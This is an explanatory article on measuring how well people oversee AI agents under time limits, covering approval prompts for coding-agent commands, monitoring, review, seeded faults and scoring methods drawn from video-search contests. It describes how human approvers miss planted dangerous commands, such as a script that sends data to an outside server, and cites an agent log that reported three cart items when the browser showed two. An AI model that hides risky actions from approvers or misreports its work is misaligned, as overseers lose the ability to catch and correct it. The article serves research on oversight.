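# Measuring how well people oversee AI with the help of a tool under time limits

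## What is measured when a person and a tool share a task

People now do many jobs together with software. An archivist finds a film clip with the help of a search tool. A developer lets an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps on its own) write code, and intervenes when it goes wrong. The result depends on the person, the software and how well the two suit each other, so researchers have to test them together to measure it. They usually set a time limit, because people at work rarely have as long as they would like. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and nobody can tell whether that oversight works without some way of measuring it.

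### What a score of 80% leaves open

Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent to fix a fault in a program. The agent stops to ask for permission to run a command in the shell, the text interface through which a program can alter or delete files. This request is called an approval prompt, and the developer has a few seconds to accept or refuse it before returning to other work. The decision matters because, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any sign in the finished code.

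Now suppose a researcher gives the developer 100 such prompts, 20 of them for dangerous commands, and finds that 80 of the decisions were right. A developer who approves everything without reading it would get that score, and so would one who refuses all 20 dangerous commands along with 20 of the 80 harmless ones. The first developer gives no protection, while the second gives complete protection but holds up a quarter of the agent's legitimate work. If only one of the 100 commands had been dangerous, approving everything would have scored 99%.

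scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, so a player who approved everything would have been right about 66% of the time, and 7% of players did that. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only about 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe commands.

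The score also does not show what caused the errors. The developer may not know what the command does. The screen may cut off the end of a long line, or the agent may propose commands so obscure that nobody could judge them in five seconds. The 80% is the score for this developer with this screen and agent, on these prompts and at this speed, and changing any of these could change it.

The operator is the person who uses the tool to do the task, and the tool is the interface and any automation behind it. Joint performance is what the two achieve together, rather than what either achieves alone. To score it, researchers need an answer key, which in the example is the list of the 20 dangerous commands. A hit is a fault that the operator catches, a miss is a fault that the operator lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless item that the operator wrongly flags or blocks. The developer who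 approved everything made 20 misses and no false alarms, while the cautious one made 20 false alarms and no misses. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a fault. It is 20% in the example, about 34% in the game, and much lower in most people's daily work.

Operators also differ in their experience with the tool. A novice operator is new to it, and an expert has practised with it. This experience is separate from knowledge of the subject, so an engineer with twenty years of experience is still a novice on the first day with a new agent.

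These distinctions already matter for commercial decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a session of ordinary approval prompts, one of which had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check that Anthropic offers in place of the prompts blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Both figures are hit rates. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from this experiment for either the testers or the check, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The company was also testing its own product, on people whose own projects were not at risk. Still, a hit rate of 13.6% is very low, and Anthropic cited the result in August 2026 when it made the automatic check the default for new sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent,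 on several plans. OpenAI had released a similar option for its own coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes that option as a separate agent that approves or denies actions in the user's place.

### Four jobs

Approving commands is one of four jobs that come up often in this field, along with searching an archive, monitoring a running system and reviewing finished work.

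In a search, the operator sees a query form, rows of small images or text snippets, and perhaps a video player, and has to decide which item to submit. Much of the research uses known-item search, in which the operator has to find one particular item that they know is in the collection. The operator can submit the wrong item or find nothing before time runs out. *The Video Browser Showdown* (Schoeffmann, Ahlström and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which operators looked for 20-second clips in hour-long recordings of Flemish television news. One clip came from a long interview that the broadcaster had cut into several pieces, and many operators submitted an earlier piece. Prevalence is not a factor in known-item search, because every task has a right answer in the material.

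In monitoring, the operator watches a stream of log lines, alerts or live views of a screen, most of it normal, and decides from moment to moment whether to step in. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat this as a signal detection problem in which the operator gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify an intervention. They describe three ways this can fail. The cue may reach the screen late or not at all. The operator may miss it because the interface is poor, the display is too brief or their attention has lapsed. Or the operator may notice the cue and misread it. Timing matters more in monitoring than in other oversight tasks, since an alarm raised after the agent has deleted the files is of little use. Operators often step in for less dramatic reasons, though. In a survey of 203 users of coding agents by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they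 stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

With an approval prompt, the agent stops and waits, so the operator doesn't have to spot the right moment to act. The operator sees one proposed action, usually with some of the agent's recent history above it, and answers yes or no. The operator can make the same errors as in the opening example, misses and false alarms. The main difficulty is context, since a command that looks routine may be dangerous because of a file the agent changed ten minutes earlier. Lawyers make a similar distinction between approving and monitoring. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of a 2025 seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk by Anne Lauber-Rönsberg on this distinction. She separates a human "in the loop", who approves a system's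 output, from a human "on the loop", who watches its decisions and can intervene.

A reviewer sees the result after the agent has finished, often with a trace (a record of the agent's steps, text and screenshots), and decides whether to accept the work, correct it or send it back. The reviewer can accept faulty work or reject sound work. Reviewing can also waste time, which error counts don't measure. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that checking an agent's work can take longer than doing the task by hand.

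Researchers have good reason to test each of these jobs separately, because the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little evidence that people who are careful at one are careful at the others. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are people's accounts of their own habits and do not measure how many faults they catch.

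### Why a test of the automation is not enough

The usual way to evaluate an AI system is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that the system attempts without help. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most benchmarks for agents measure whether the agent reaches a given output on its own, not how well it supports human oversight. The 2026 paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly objects that developers judge agents mostly by outcomes such as speed and accuracy, and it stresses that users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent.

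A benchmark is useful for estimating how often the agent goes wrong, and so how many faults the operator will face. It doesn't show how many faults will remain once the operator has finished, and that number can be higher than the designers expect for several reasons.

The operator may overlook what the tool shows. In the scalex.dev game, the threat players missed most often was the command "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". That script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history log displayed the script just above the prompt, but 64.7% of players still approved the command. An engineer who checked only whether the interface displayed the evidence would have passed the interface.

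The operator may also trust the tool too much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, to order a pizza. One participant added two side dishes, read in the agent's log that three items had gone into the cart, and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The operator may also run out of time. In one task of the 2013 video contest, the clip came from a teaser that recurred through the programme in slightly different versions. Four of the five expert operators in the analysis failed to find the right version within three minutes, although their tools were among the more advanced of the day. Schoeffmann and colleagues gave the experts' ten tasks to 16 people who had only an ordinary video player, and five of them failed on that clip. Over all ten tasks, the people with the ordinary player averaged 74.8 points out of 100,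 and the experts with specialised tools averaged 71.7. These results make it hard to assume that better automation leads to better joint performance, but they do not establish that the tools were useless. Each tool had only one expert, the experts worked in front of an audience while the others sat in a quiet room, and the tools were much faster on most tasks.

Two tools with the same accuracy can affect their operators differently. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites several earlier experiments in which a detection tool's false alarms harmed people's performance and trust more than its misses did. This effect may not be general, because most of those experiments used targets that were hard to see, and the difference largely disappeared when the errors were obvious. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of a tool's errors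 are false alarms and how many are misses, so it can't reveal such an effect.

An operator can also improve the result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence as mixed and points to cases in which operators caught an automated system's errors. A benchmark of the automation alone cannot measure this benefit either.

### Where the methods come from

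One line of work began with search engines. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, gave researchers shared collections, queries and an answer key so that they could compare their programs fairly. TRECVID later did the same for video. When a person steers the search, Schoeffmann and colleagues argue, comparing tools also requires the same kind of users, the same time limit and the same surroundings. The Video Browser Showdown, first held in 2012 at a conference in Klagenfurt, Austria, put this into practice by having operators compete live on identical tasks. In 2013 the tools' developers served as the experts, and volunteers from the audience served as novices after a ten-minute introduction. The volunteers were multimedia researchers or doctoral students, so they were novices only with the tools. *On influential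 trends in interactive video retrieval* (Lokoc, Bailer and colleagues, 2018) analysed the contests of 2015 to 2017 and also compared interactive tools with fully automatic ones.

The other line of research is human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which examined the problem in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but deprives them of the practice they need to do so. Later researchers studied situation awareness, which is how well operators grasp what the system is doing, and appropriate reliance, which is whether they trust it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the central worry in this literature as a trade-off between relying too heavily on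 the automation and doing everything oneself. Much of this applies directly to AI agents, and two speakers at the 2025 seminar, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg, argued that many supposedly new problems of AI oversight are "not so new at all". Gaube and colleagues agree that the older research addressed similar problems, but hold that the scale, complexity and opacity of present AI systems also call for new forms of oversight.

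## Building the tasks and the answer key

Building the tasks and answer key for a test involves choosing the material, defining a correct answer, deciding what to tell the operator, checking the difficulty in a pilot, and keeping the tasks secret until the test. The Video Browser Showdown is a good example because its organisers make these decisions every year and publish what they did. *Results of the 2025 Video Browser Showdown* (Rossetto, Schoeffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the edition held in Nara, Japan, which had 17 teams and 37 participants.

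### Choosing the material

The operators in Nara searched nearly 4,000 hours of video. About 3,800 hours came from V3C, a collection of 28,450 Vimeo videos on all kinds of subjects. The organisers added 28 hours of short underwater clips and about 100 hours of gynaecological surgery. V3C is hard to search mainly because of its size, and the two smaller collections because their scenes look alike. A phrase like "fish above a reef" does little to narrow the search among underwater clips.

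The choice of material can change the result. In *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?*, Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues (2026) had AI agents operate a search tool without human help on 81 tasks from the 2024 to 2026 contests. When the task was to find a particular clip, the agents came close to the human experts on V3C, fell far behind on the underwater videos and solved none of the surgical tasks. The agents worked from written descriptions while the experts had seen the clips, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, a test on V3C alone would have made the agents look much better. Similarly, results from testing approval prompts only on web development may not apply to database administration.

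### Defining a correct answer

The 2025 contest had five types of task:

| Task | What the operator receives | Time limit | Who checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual known-item search | The clip itself, playing in a loop | 5 minutes | The contest server |
| Textual known-item search | A written description, with details added after 60 and 120 seconds | 7 minutes | The contest server |
| Conversational known-item search | A short summary, then answers to the operators' questions | 7 minutes | The contest server |
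| Ad-hoc video search | A short description of a kind of scene, of which the operator finds as many examples as possible | 5 minutes | Live judges |
| Question answering | A looped clip and a written question about the video | 5 minutes | Live judges where the server cannot check |

In known-item search, the organisers pick the target, so they have the answer key before the contest begins. They still have to decide how exact an answer must be. Willis, Bernstein and Rossetto (2024), in *Task Presentation and Human Perception in Interactive Video Retrieval*, asked 200 people to search for short video segments and accepted an answer only if it fell inside the segment. They received 351 correct answers and another 391 that missed the segment by 30 seconds or less. Those near misses would have been good enough for someone who only wants to watch the film again, but not for someone who needs the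 exact moment to quote a speech.

Ad-hoc search has no complete answer key, because nobody has watched all 4,000 hours and listed every scene that fits. In question answering, operators can express the same correct answer in several ways or in different languages. The organisers therefore had judges assess these answers by hand during the contest. Eight researchers judged at least one session in 2025.

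Live judges see only what somebody submits, so they can decide whether an answer is right but can't tell how many good scenes everyone missed. These incomplete judgments also make the tasks harder to reuse. When Jäckl and colleagues ran their agents on old ad-hoc tasks, they could score an answer only if it came within one second of one that the judges had already assessed. They left all other answers unjudged, although some may have been correct. They also needed a rule for cases where the archive held both a positive and a negative judgment within that second. Likewise, if researchers build an answer key for oversight tasks by checking only the items that operators flag, they can count hits and false alarms but learn nothing about the faults that every operator missed.

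The organisers can sometimes avoid the problem of multiple correct answers by narrowing the task to one video. One question in 2025 was "How many cups of sour cream did they get?", which makes sense for one video but could have many answers across thousands. Rossetto, Schoeffmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Results of the 2024 Video Browser Showdown* that it would be desirable to ask about the whole collection without showing a clip. The organisers show a clip from the right video because they would otherwise have to guarantee that only one answer exists.

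### Deciding what the operator knows

The three kinds of known-item search differ in what the operator knows about the target. An operator who watches a looped clip can study every detail, including a watermark in the corner. With a written description, the operator knows only what the writer mentioned.

The details a writer includes in a task description can greatly affect how many tasks are solved. Jäckl and colleagues could not give their agents the clips, because the contest's rules forbid using a clip or a frame from it as a search query, which would largely turn the task into automatic image matching. Instead, the agents received descriptions, some from an AI model and some from computer science graduates who had watched each clip for three minutes. On the 16 question-answering tasks, the agents solved 11 or 12 in each run with the model's descriptions and between 7 and 12 with the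 graduates' descriptions. The graduates had sometimes left out details that the agents needed to find the video.

In textual search, the organisers add hints after 60 and 120 seconds to imitate a person who gradually remembers more, so several scenes may fit the description until the last hint arrives. The part of the agents' software that inspected candidate scenes submitted 30 wrong answers in textual search, 28 of them before the last hint. When Jäckl and colleagues had it recheck those 28 scenes with all the hints, it rejected 26. Most of these errors therefore seem to have come from answering too early rather than from misreading the video. Researchers who release information in stages should record when each answer came so that they can tell these two kinds of error apart.

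In conversational search, introduced in 2025, operators can ask for the details they want. Five to ten minutes before the task starts, three senior judges watch the target clip in a loop for 100 seconds. One of them then gives the room a summary, which in 2025 was 13 to 36 words long. Operators ask questions aloud or in a chat, and everyone receives each answer at the same time.

People who look for a video in ordinary life usually rely on a partial memory of a scene they saw some time ago, without a looped clip or a written description. This is difficult to reproduce in a test. *Considering Human Perception and Memory in Interactive Multimedia Retrieval Evaluations* (2021) points out that operators may not memorise a scene well enough if they see it only once before the task, but if it plays in a loop, they can use very specific details that they would not have remembered.

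Willis and colleagues tested how much the presentation matters. They prepared five versions of the task for each of five videos. The first showed the original clip. The second and third showed the clip with less colour and detail, using a model that estimates which images people remember. One blurred whole frames according to how forgettable they were, and the other blurred only the forgettable parts of the picture. The fourth showed a new clip that an AI video generator made, in most cases from a description of the original. The fifth gave a written description, using only the first of the contest's hints.

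The researchers recruited 200 participants online and divided them into five groups. Each participant searched for all five videos and saw a different version each time, and the groups differed in which version went with which video. Everyone used the same simple search tool, which accepted only text queries. They had three minutes per task to find the segment among about 500 other videos, with no limit on wrong answers.

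| What the participant saw | Tasks solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 59% | 98 seconds |
| Clip with forgettable regions blurred | 52% | 96 seconds |
| Clip with forgettable frames blurred | 46% | 105 seconds |
| Written description | 17% | 118 seconds |
| AI-generated clip | 3% | 131 seconds |

Participants solved more than three times as many tasks with the original clip as with the written description, even though the tool and the videos were the same. The solve rate therefore depends on how the task is presented as well as on the tool, so it would be a serious mistake to compare two tools that researchers tested with different presentations.

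The size of the gap also depends on the definition of a correct answer. About 27% of the answers in the original-clip tasks fell inside the right segment, compared with 7% in the written-description tasks. If any moment in the right video had counted, the figures would have been 75% and 58%. These figures are rough because they include repeated attempts, but they suggest that people with a written description often found the right video and could not tell which part of it was being described.

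The study has two further limits. It used only five videos, and results varied a lot between them. More importantly, nobody searched from memory. The blurred clips imitated forgetting, and Willis and colleagues acknowledge that they had not checked how closely the imitation matches real forgetting. They propose a follow-up in which people watch a clip, wait, and only then search for it. They kept the same figures in the journal version, *Effects of Human Cognition-Inspired Task Presentation on Interactive Video Retrieval* (2025), and again question whether existing contests represent real searches well.

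Researchers who test oversight have to choose whether to tell participants that there is an error. A code reviewer at work doesn't know whether there is anything to find, unlike someone searching for an item they know exists. If the researchers say "find the error in this program", they have already made the reviewer's most important decision, whether to look further or accept the work. They also have to consider who set the agent's task. A developer who wrote the instructions knows what the result should look like, while a participant who reads somebody else's instructions has only a written description of it.

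### Piloting the tasks and keeping them unseen

Researchers should try the tasks on a few people before the main experiment. Willis and colleagues began with ten videos and dropped three because the AI-generated versions were poor. They then asked 28 researchers experienced in video search to compare the remaining clips, and removed a third type of blurring that looked too similar to the original. They also used test runs to confirm that three minutes and 500 other videos made the tasks workably difficult.

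Even so, one bad task got through. No participant solved the AI-generated version of one video, and many submitted the same wrong video. That video looked more like the generated clip than the real target did, so following the hint sensibly led participants to the wrong answer. When many people give the same wrong answer, researchers should inspect the task before blaming the operators or the tool.

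Tasks can also be too easy. According to Video Browser Showdown's *VBS 2025* page, all the search tasks in Nara "could be solved, most of them very quickly". That reflects well on the tools, but if nearly every operator solves a task, researchers can compare operators only by speed. Keeping only tasks of medium difficulty makes it easier to compare tools, but the average score then no longer estimates how operators would do on ordinary work. For example, a hit rate may be 50% only because the researchers removed the faults that everyone caught.

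The contest's organisers keep only the tasks secret. They make the video collections available for download in advance because teams need to index them with their tools. They also arrange the room so that teams can see the task clearly but each other's screens less well. The call for the 2027 Video Browser Showdown forbids recording the screen that shows the tasks.

Once a contest is over, its tasks go into a public archive and lose much of their value as a fresh test. PraK V4 won the 2026 Video Browser Showdown, according to the contest's *Hall of Fame*. Jäckl and colleagues connected their agents to its search engine and ran them on tasks from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The PraK team had competed in both earlier years, so its developers knew those tasks when they built V4. This is a reason to give more weight to the 2026 tasks, although nothing in the results shows that knowing the earlier ones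 helped.

In oversight tests, the main risk of leaked answers comes from the operators. A developer who has learned that a harmless-looking command was a trap will watch for it from then on and may tell colleagues. Researchers therefore need new faults whenever they retest the same people.

### Seeded and natural faults

A test of oversight needs faulty items. Researchers can plant faults in the material, called seeded faults, or collect errors that an AI system made on its own. Anthropic used seeded faults in its experiment with approval prompts.

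Seeding faults lets researchers score hits and misses without a panel of judges, because they know where each fault is. They can also give every operator the same fault at the same point in the work, and include enough faults to get a useful result in an hour.

Seeded faults, however, may be artificial. Researchers can only plant faults that they think of, and they tend to think of faults with a clear right answer. A misunderstanding of the task is much harder to plant than a command that deletes files, yet misunderstandings were a more common reason for stepping in than risky commands in the survey by Wu and colleagues. A seeded fault can also stand out for the wrong reason, for example because it has nothing to do with what the agent was just doing. The operator may then notice that something is odd without understanding the danger, and the test will overstate how well people catch real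 faults. Researchers can reduce this risk by copying faults from records of real failures and fitting them to the surrounding work.

Natural errors avoid these problems, but using them takes a lot of time. If an agent makes a serious error in 2% of its actions, the researchers need about 1,000 actions to include 20 natural errors. An expert has to check all 1,000 to build the answer key, and then an operator who spends 30 seconds on each would need more than eight hours. Including a larger share of faulty actions would save time, but operators may behave differently when faults are common.

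The answer key for natural errors is also less certain. The expert may miss some errors, and two experts may disagree about others. If an agent renames a function that nobody asked it to touch, one reviewer may call that an error and another may call it tidying up. Researchers can have several experts label each item and report how often they disagree. They can also remove the disputed items, but this makes the test easier than real work.

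Even with seeded errors, scoring requires some judgment, because an agent's work may also contain natural errors. If the answer key lists only the seeded errors, an operator's correct flag on a natural one will be marked as a false alarm. Researchers should therefore examine every unexpected flag, much as the contest's live judges examine answers that no key covers.

### Why the test needs correct items

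Correct items are the only way to measure false alarms, and so to tell a careful operator from one who rejects everything.

Results from Jäckl and colleagues illustrate why a test needs right answers as well as wrong ones, although they tested an automatic check rather than a person. Their agents had submitted many wrong answers in ad-hoc search, so they added a second check that looked for evidence against each answer. It rejected 56 of 169 wrong answers (33%), but a check that rejected everything would have scored 100% on those. The researchers could measure false rejections because they also ran the check on 552 right answers, of which it rejected 27 (5%). It therefore removed about one right answer for every two wrong ones, and the share of wrong answers in the final list fell from 23% to 18%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

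The correct items have to be as demanding as the faulty ones. If every dangerous command in a test is long and obscure and every safe one is short and familiar, operators can do well by judging length. It is better to pair faulty and correct items that look alike. For the "npm run analyze" prompt in the scalex.dev game, a matching item would show the same command with a harmless script, so that operators could tell the two apart only by reading the script. Researchers also need to confirm that the correct items are correct, since operators would otherwise be penalised for noticing a fault the researchers had missed.

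### Comparability and realism

Many of these choices trade comparability against realism. Textual known-item search is easy to repeat, because every operator gets the same words after the same number of seconds. It is less realistic, because the hints arrive whether or not they help. Conversational search is closer to how a coworker might help someone find a video, and Rossetto and colleagues write that it was introduced partly because people have become more familiar with chatbots. They also note that it is "less comparable when run in different sessions", since operators may ask completely different questions and so receive different hints. Within one session the comparison is fairer, because everyone hears every answer. The organisers nevertheless plan to use conversational tasks again in 2027, and to make looped clips the minority.

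Oversight researchers face the same difficulty if they let operators question an agent about its plan, and it is harder to solve because operators usually work alone. An answer given to one operator does not reach the others, so two people who ask different questions are no longer judging the same item. Researchers can write the agent's answers in advance, which keeps the item the same for everyone, but then the agent cannot usefully answer unexpected questions. If they let the agent answer freely, they should record each conversation so that they can check whether an operator who missed a fault had received the information needed to catch it.

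## Setting the time limit and scoring speed

Once the tasks and the answer key are ready, researchers have to decide how much time each operator gets and how much speed counts toward the score. Either decision can change which of two tools scores higher, even if the operators do the same work.

### What a time limit does

A time limit makes sessions comparable. If one developer spends two minutes checking an agent's code and another spends an hour, the second may catch more faults only because of the extra time.

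A limit also forces operators to choose between speed and care, because people can usually work faster if they accept more errors. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Suppose reviewers with one tool take 20 seconds per item and catch 70% of the faults, while reviewers with another tool take 60 seconds and catch 85%. The slower tool may be better at revealing faults, or its users may have taken more care. Researchers can't tell which unless they compare the tools with the same amount of time per item.

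Operators change how they work when time is short. Rossetto, Amiri Parian and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning-based Concept Detection in vitrivr at the Video Browser Showdown 2019*, describe what they learned from winning that year's contest with their search tool, vitrivr. Under the time limit, looking through a long list of results worked better than refining the query to shorten it. Users also typed almost all their queries, although the tool accepted sketches, because typing was quicker. In one task the tool found the right clip, but both users overlooked it. These are a team's impressions of its own tool, not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a short limit favours whatever an operator can do quickly, so features that take time to use may look worse than they would in unhurried work.

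Finally, a limit cuts off unfinished attempts. If an operator hasn't finished after five minutes, researchers know only that the operator needed longer. That could mean ten more seconds or more than another hour.

### Four kinds of clock

A hard cut-off stops every attempt at a task after the same amount of time. The Video Browser Showdown uses one of five or seven minutes, depending on the type of task. This makes the results easy to compare, but operators can't use time saved on an easy task for a hard one.

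Under a soft deadline, participants see that their time is up but can still finish. Researchers can combine this with a later hard cut-off. For example, the timer could turn red after three minutes, and the software could close the item after four and mark it as timed out. Slow participants then have an extra minute to finish, and researchers can use the marks to check whether timed-out items affect the result. But some people hurry when the timer turns red and others ignore it, so researchers still need to record the actual times.

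With one clock for the whole session, operators divide the time themselves. An operator who has an hour for 20 items can spend 30 seconds on a simple one and ten minutes on one that looks suspicious. Many real jobs are like this, and deciding where to look closely is part of the skill. But some operators never reach the last items, so researchers should vary the order so that the same items don't always come last.

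In self-paced studies, researchers set no time limit and record how long people choose to take. One such study, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), found that people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong advice from an AI, but also rejected more of its correct advice. They may have taken longer on the items where they already doubted the advice, so this doesn't establish that extra time makes people more sceptical.

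Tests of oversight also need a rule for when the operator doesn't answer in time. If the real agent waits for permission, a late answer only causes a delay. If it goes ahead after a while, silence has the same effect as approval, so researchers should count an unanswered dangerous command as a miss.

### How the Video Browser Showdown scores speed

Schall, Bailer and colleagues, in *Interactive Multimodal Video Search*, give the known-item score that they took over from the 2022 contest. Each task had a limit of 300 seconds, and an operator who solved it received

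score = 50 + (300 − t)/6 − 10w

where t is the time of the correct answer in seconds and w is the number of wrong submissions before it. An operator who finds the clip after 60 seconds gets 90 points, or 80 after one wrong submission. A correct answer in the last second still earns 50 points, while an unsolved task earns nothing.

The formula deducts one point for every six seconds and 10 points for a wrong submission, so a wrong submission loses as many points as a full minute. Suppose an operator has found a likely clip and could make sure of it in 15 seconds, which would lose 2.5 points. If the check would reveal any error, it raises the expected score only when the chance of being wrong is above 25%. That is reasonable in a contest, where a wrong clip does no harm. It would be a bad rule for approving an agent's commands, because it would reward operators for skipping a 15-second check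 on a command that had a one-in-five chance of deleting their data. Researchers who want to combine speed and errors in one score for oversight have to base the penalty for a miss on the damage it would do.

The contest has changed this price over the years. Cobârzan, Schoeffmann and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive video search tools*, give the formula for 2015:

score = (100 − 50 × t/T)/p

Here T is the time limit of eight minutes. The divisor p was 1 for up to two submissions, and the number of submissions minus one after that. An operator could therefore make one wrong submission without penalty, but two wrong submissions before the right one halved the score. Cobârzan and colleagues explain that the divisor was meant to discourage trial and error, and the falling score to make teams search as fast as possible.

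Speed still counted for less than solving the task. Under the formula, a team that solved a task with at most one wrong submission scored at least 50 points for it, however long it took. The slowest team in 2015, whose tool relied heavily on the person's own effort, took almost twice as long as the next slowest and still came third of nine.

The 2015 score depends on the time limit, so a correct answer after three minutes earns about 81 points with an eight-minute limit and 75 with a six-minute limit. The organisers had used six minutes for archive searches in 2014, when the collection held about 40 hours of video, and moved to eight when it grew to about 100 hours. Rossetto, Gasser and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Video Retrieval in the Age of Deep Learning*, report that the organisers extended the limit for textual searches from seven to eight minutes in 2019 because the tasks were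 hard. By 2025 that limit was back to seven minutes. These changes make sense for a contest, but they make it risky to compare scores or solve rates across years.

Researchers also have to decide whose time counts when several people use the same tool. Schall and colleagues had four people use each of the three best tools from the 2022 contest on 57 tasks, which gave 228 attempts per tool. The users solved 199, 198 and 198 of them, and their average individual scores were also nearly the same, at 73.0 for vibro, 72.6 for CVHunter and 73.4 for Visione. The contest counted only the fastest correct answer from each team. By that rule the scores were 87.9, 85.8 and 78.8, which moved Visione from slightly ahead to clearly last. Its users tended to struggle with the same tasks, while users of the other tools more often made up for each other's failures. The team score is useful to someone who will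 put several people on every search, but the individual score is a better guide for someone who will work alone. Rossetto and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest notes that the organisers scored team members individually that year, as they had in 2024.

### How the limit and the score can pick the winner

In an invented test, operators have up to seven minutes for each of ten tasks. Operators with tool A solve six tasks in one minute each and never solve the other four. Operators with tool B solve eight tasks in three minutes each and never solve the other two.

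| Measure | Tool A | Tool B | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved within 2 minutes | 6 | 0 | A |
| Tasks solved within 7 minutes | 6 | 8 | B |
| Mean time on solved tasks | 1 minute | 3 minutes | A |
| Mean time, with each failure counted as 7 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 3.8 minutes | A |
| Total score, with each solved task worth 100 points at the start and 50 at the limit | 557 | 629 | B |

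The operators and tools are the same in every row. Tool A wins by six tasks to none with a two-minute limit, assuming people would work the same way under the shorter limit, but tool B wins by eight to six with the full seven minutes.

The last two rows rank the tools differently because they score failures differently. Counting a failure as seven minutes makes it no worse than solving the task in the final second. The score in the last row gives 50 points for solving a task at the limit and none for failing, so tool B's two extra solved tasks outweigh its slowness. If a solved task were worth 100 points at the start and nothing at the limit, tool A would win by about 514 to 457. The tools would tie if solving a task at the limit were worth about 22 points.

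Which tool is better depends on its use, so no formula can settle it. Someone who answers urgent calls from a newsroom may need tool A, while someone who has to find every clip for a court case needs tool B. Researchers should choose the score to fit the intended use before they see the results.

### Attempts that the clock stops

Averaging only the solved tasks can make a better tool look worse. Suppose the developers of tool A improve it so that operators also solve a seventh task, in six minutes. The mean time on solved tasks rises from 1 minute to about 1.7 minutes, although no task takes longer than before. This method also compares tools on different tasks, because each tool's mean leaves out the tasks its users failed to solve. A tool that solved one easy task in 30 seconds and failed on the other nine would have the best mean.

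Researchers can avoid this with a time-to-event curve, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The curve S(t) gives the share of tasks still unsolved at time t. It starts at 1 and drops whenever an operator solves a task. Tool A's curve drops from 1 to 0.4 after one minute, and tool B's drops from 1 to 0.2 after three minutes. The curves cross at three minutes, so the better tool depends on the limit.

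To summarise a curve in one number, researchers can calculate the restricted mean time, which is the average time spent on a task up to a chosen limit τ:

restricted mean time = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

The restricted mean is the area under the curve up to τ. With τ at seven minutes, it is 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 minutes for tool A and 1 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8 minutes for tool B. These match the figures in the table because counting each failure as seven minutes gives the same result when every unfinished attempt runs to the limit. The restricted mean uses all ten tasks and requires no assumption about what would have happened after the time limit.

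Which tool scores better depends on the time limit, τ. If people had solved no more tasks with either tool when given more time, the tools would have tied at a limit of nine minutes, and tool B would have scored better at any longer limit. Researchers should therefore report τ and the share of tasks solved alongside the result.

Some attempts end early for other reasons, such as a lost connection. The Kaplan-Meier method keeps such an attempt in the calculation for as long as it lasted. Each time operators solve tasks, the method multiplies the unsolved share by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of tasks solved at that moment and n is the number still in progress just before it. If two of ten attempts break off after two minutes and operators solve four of the remaining eight at three minutes, the unsolved share becomes 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The method works only if the attempts broke off for reasons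 unrelated to the task. An operator who quits because the search is hopeless would probably have taken longer than the others, so treating that attempt like a lost connection makes the tool look too good.

Researchers should plot the time to a correct decision, and count a prompt with a wrong decision as unsolved until the time limit. In a video search, an operator who submits the wrong clip can keep looking, but a developer who approves a dangerous command can no longer give the right answer to that prompt. If researchers recorded only the time to a decision, a developer who approved a dangerous command after two seconds would score very well.

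### How time pressure changes judgement

Time pressure can also change how much people rely on automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images and no time limit for the rest.

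| Condition | Average error without countdown | Average error with countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 13.6 percentage points | 15.3 percentage points |
| Expert with AI estimate | 11.7 percentage points | 12.2 percentage points |

The countdown seems to have done less harm when the experts had the AI's estimate, but the evidence for this is weak. The effect of the countdown did not differ significantly between the two rounds (p = 0.46). Even the increase for experts working alone was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the expected direction (p = 0.045). The round with AI always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

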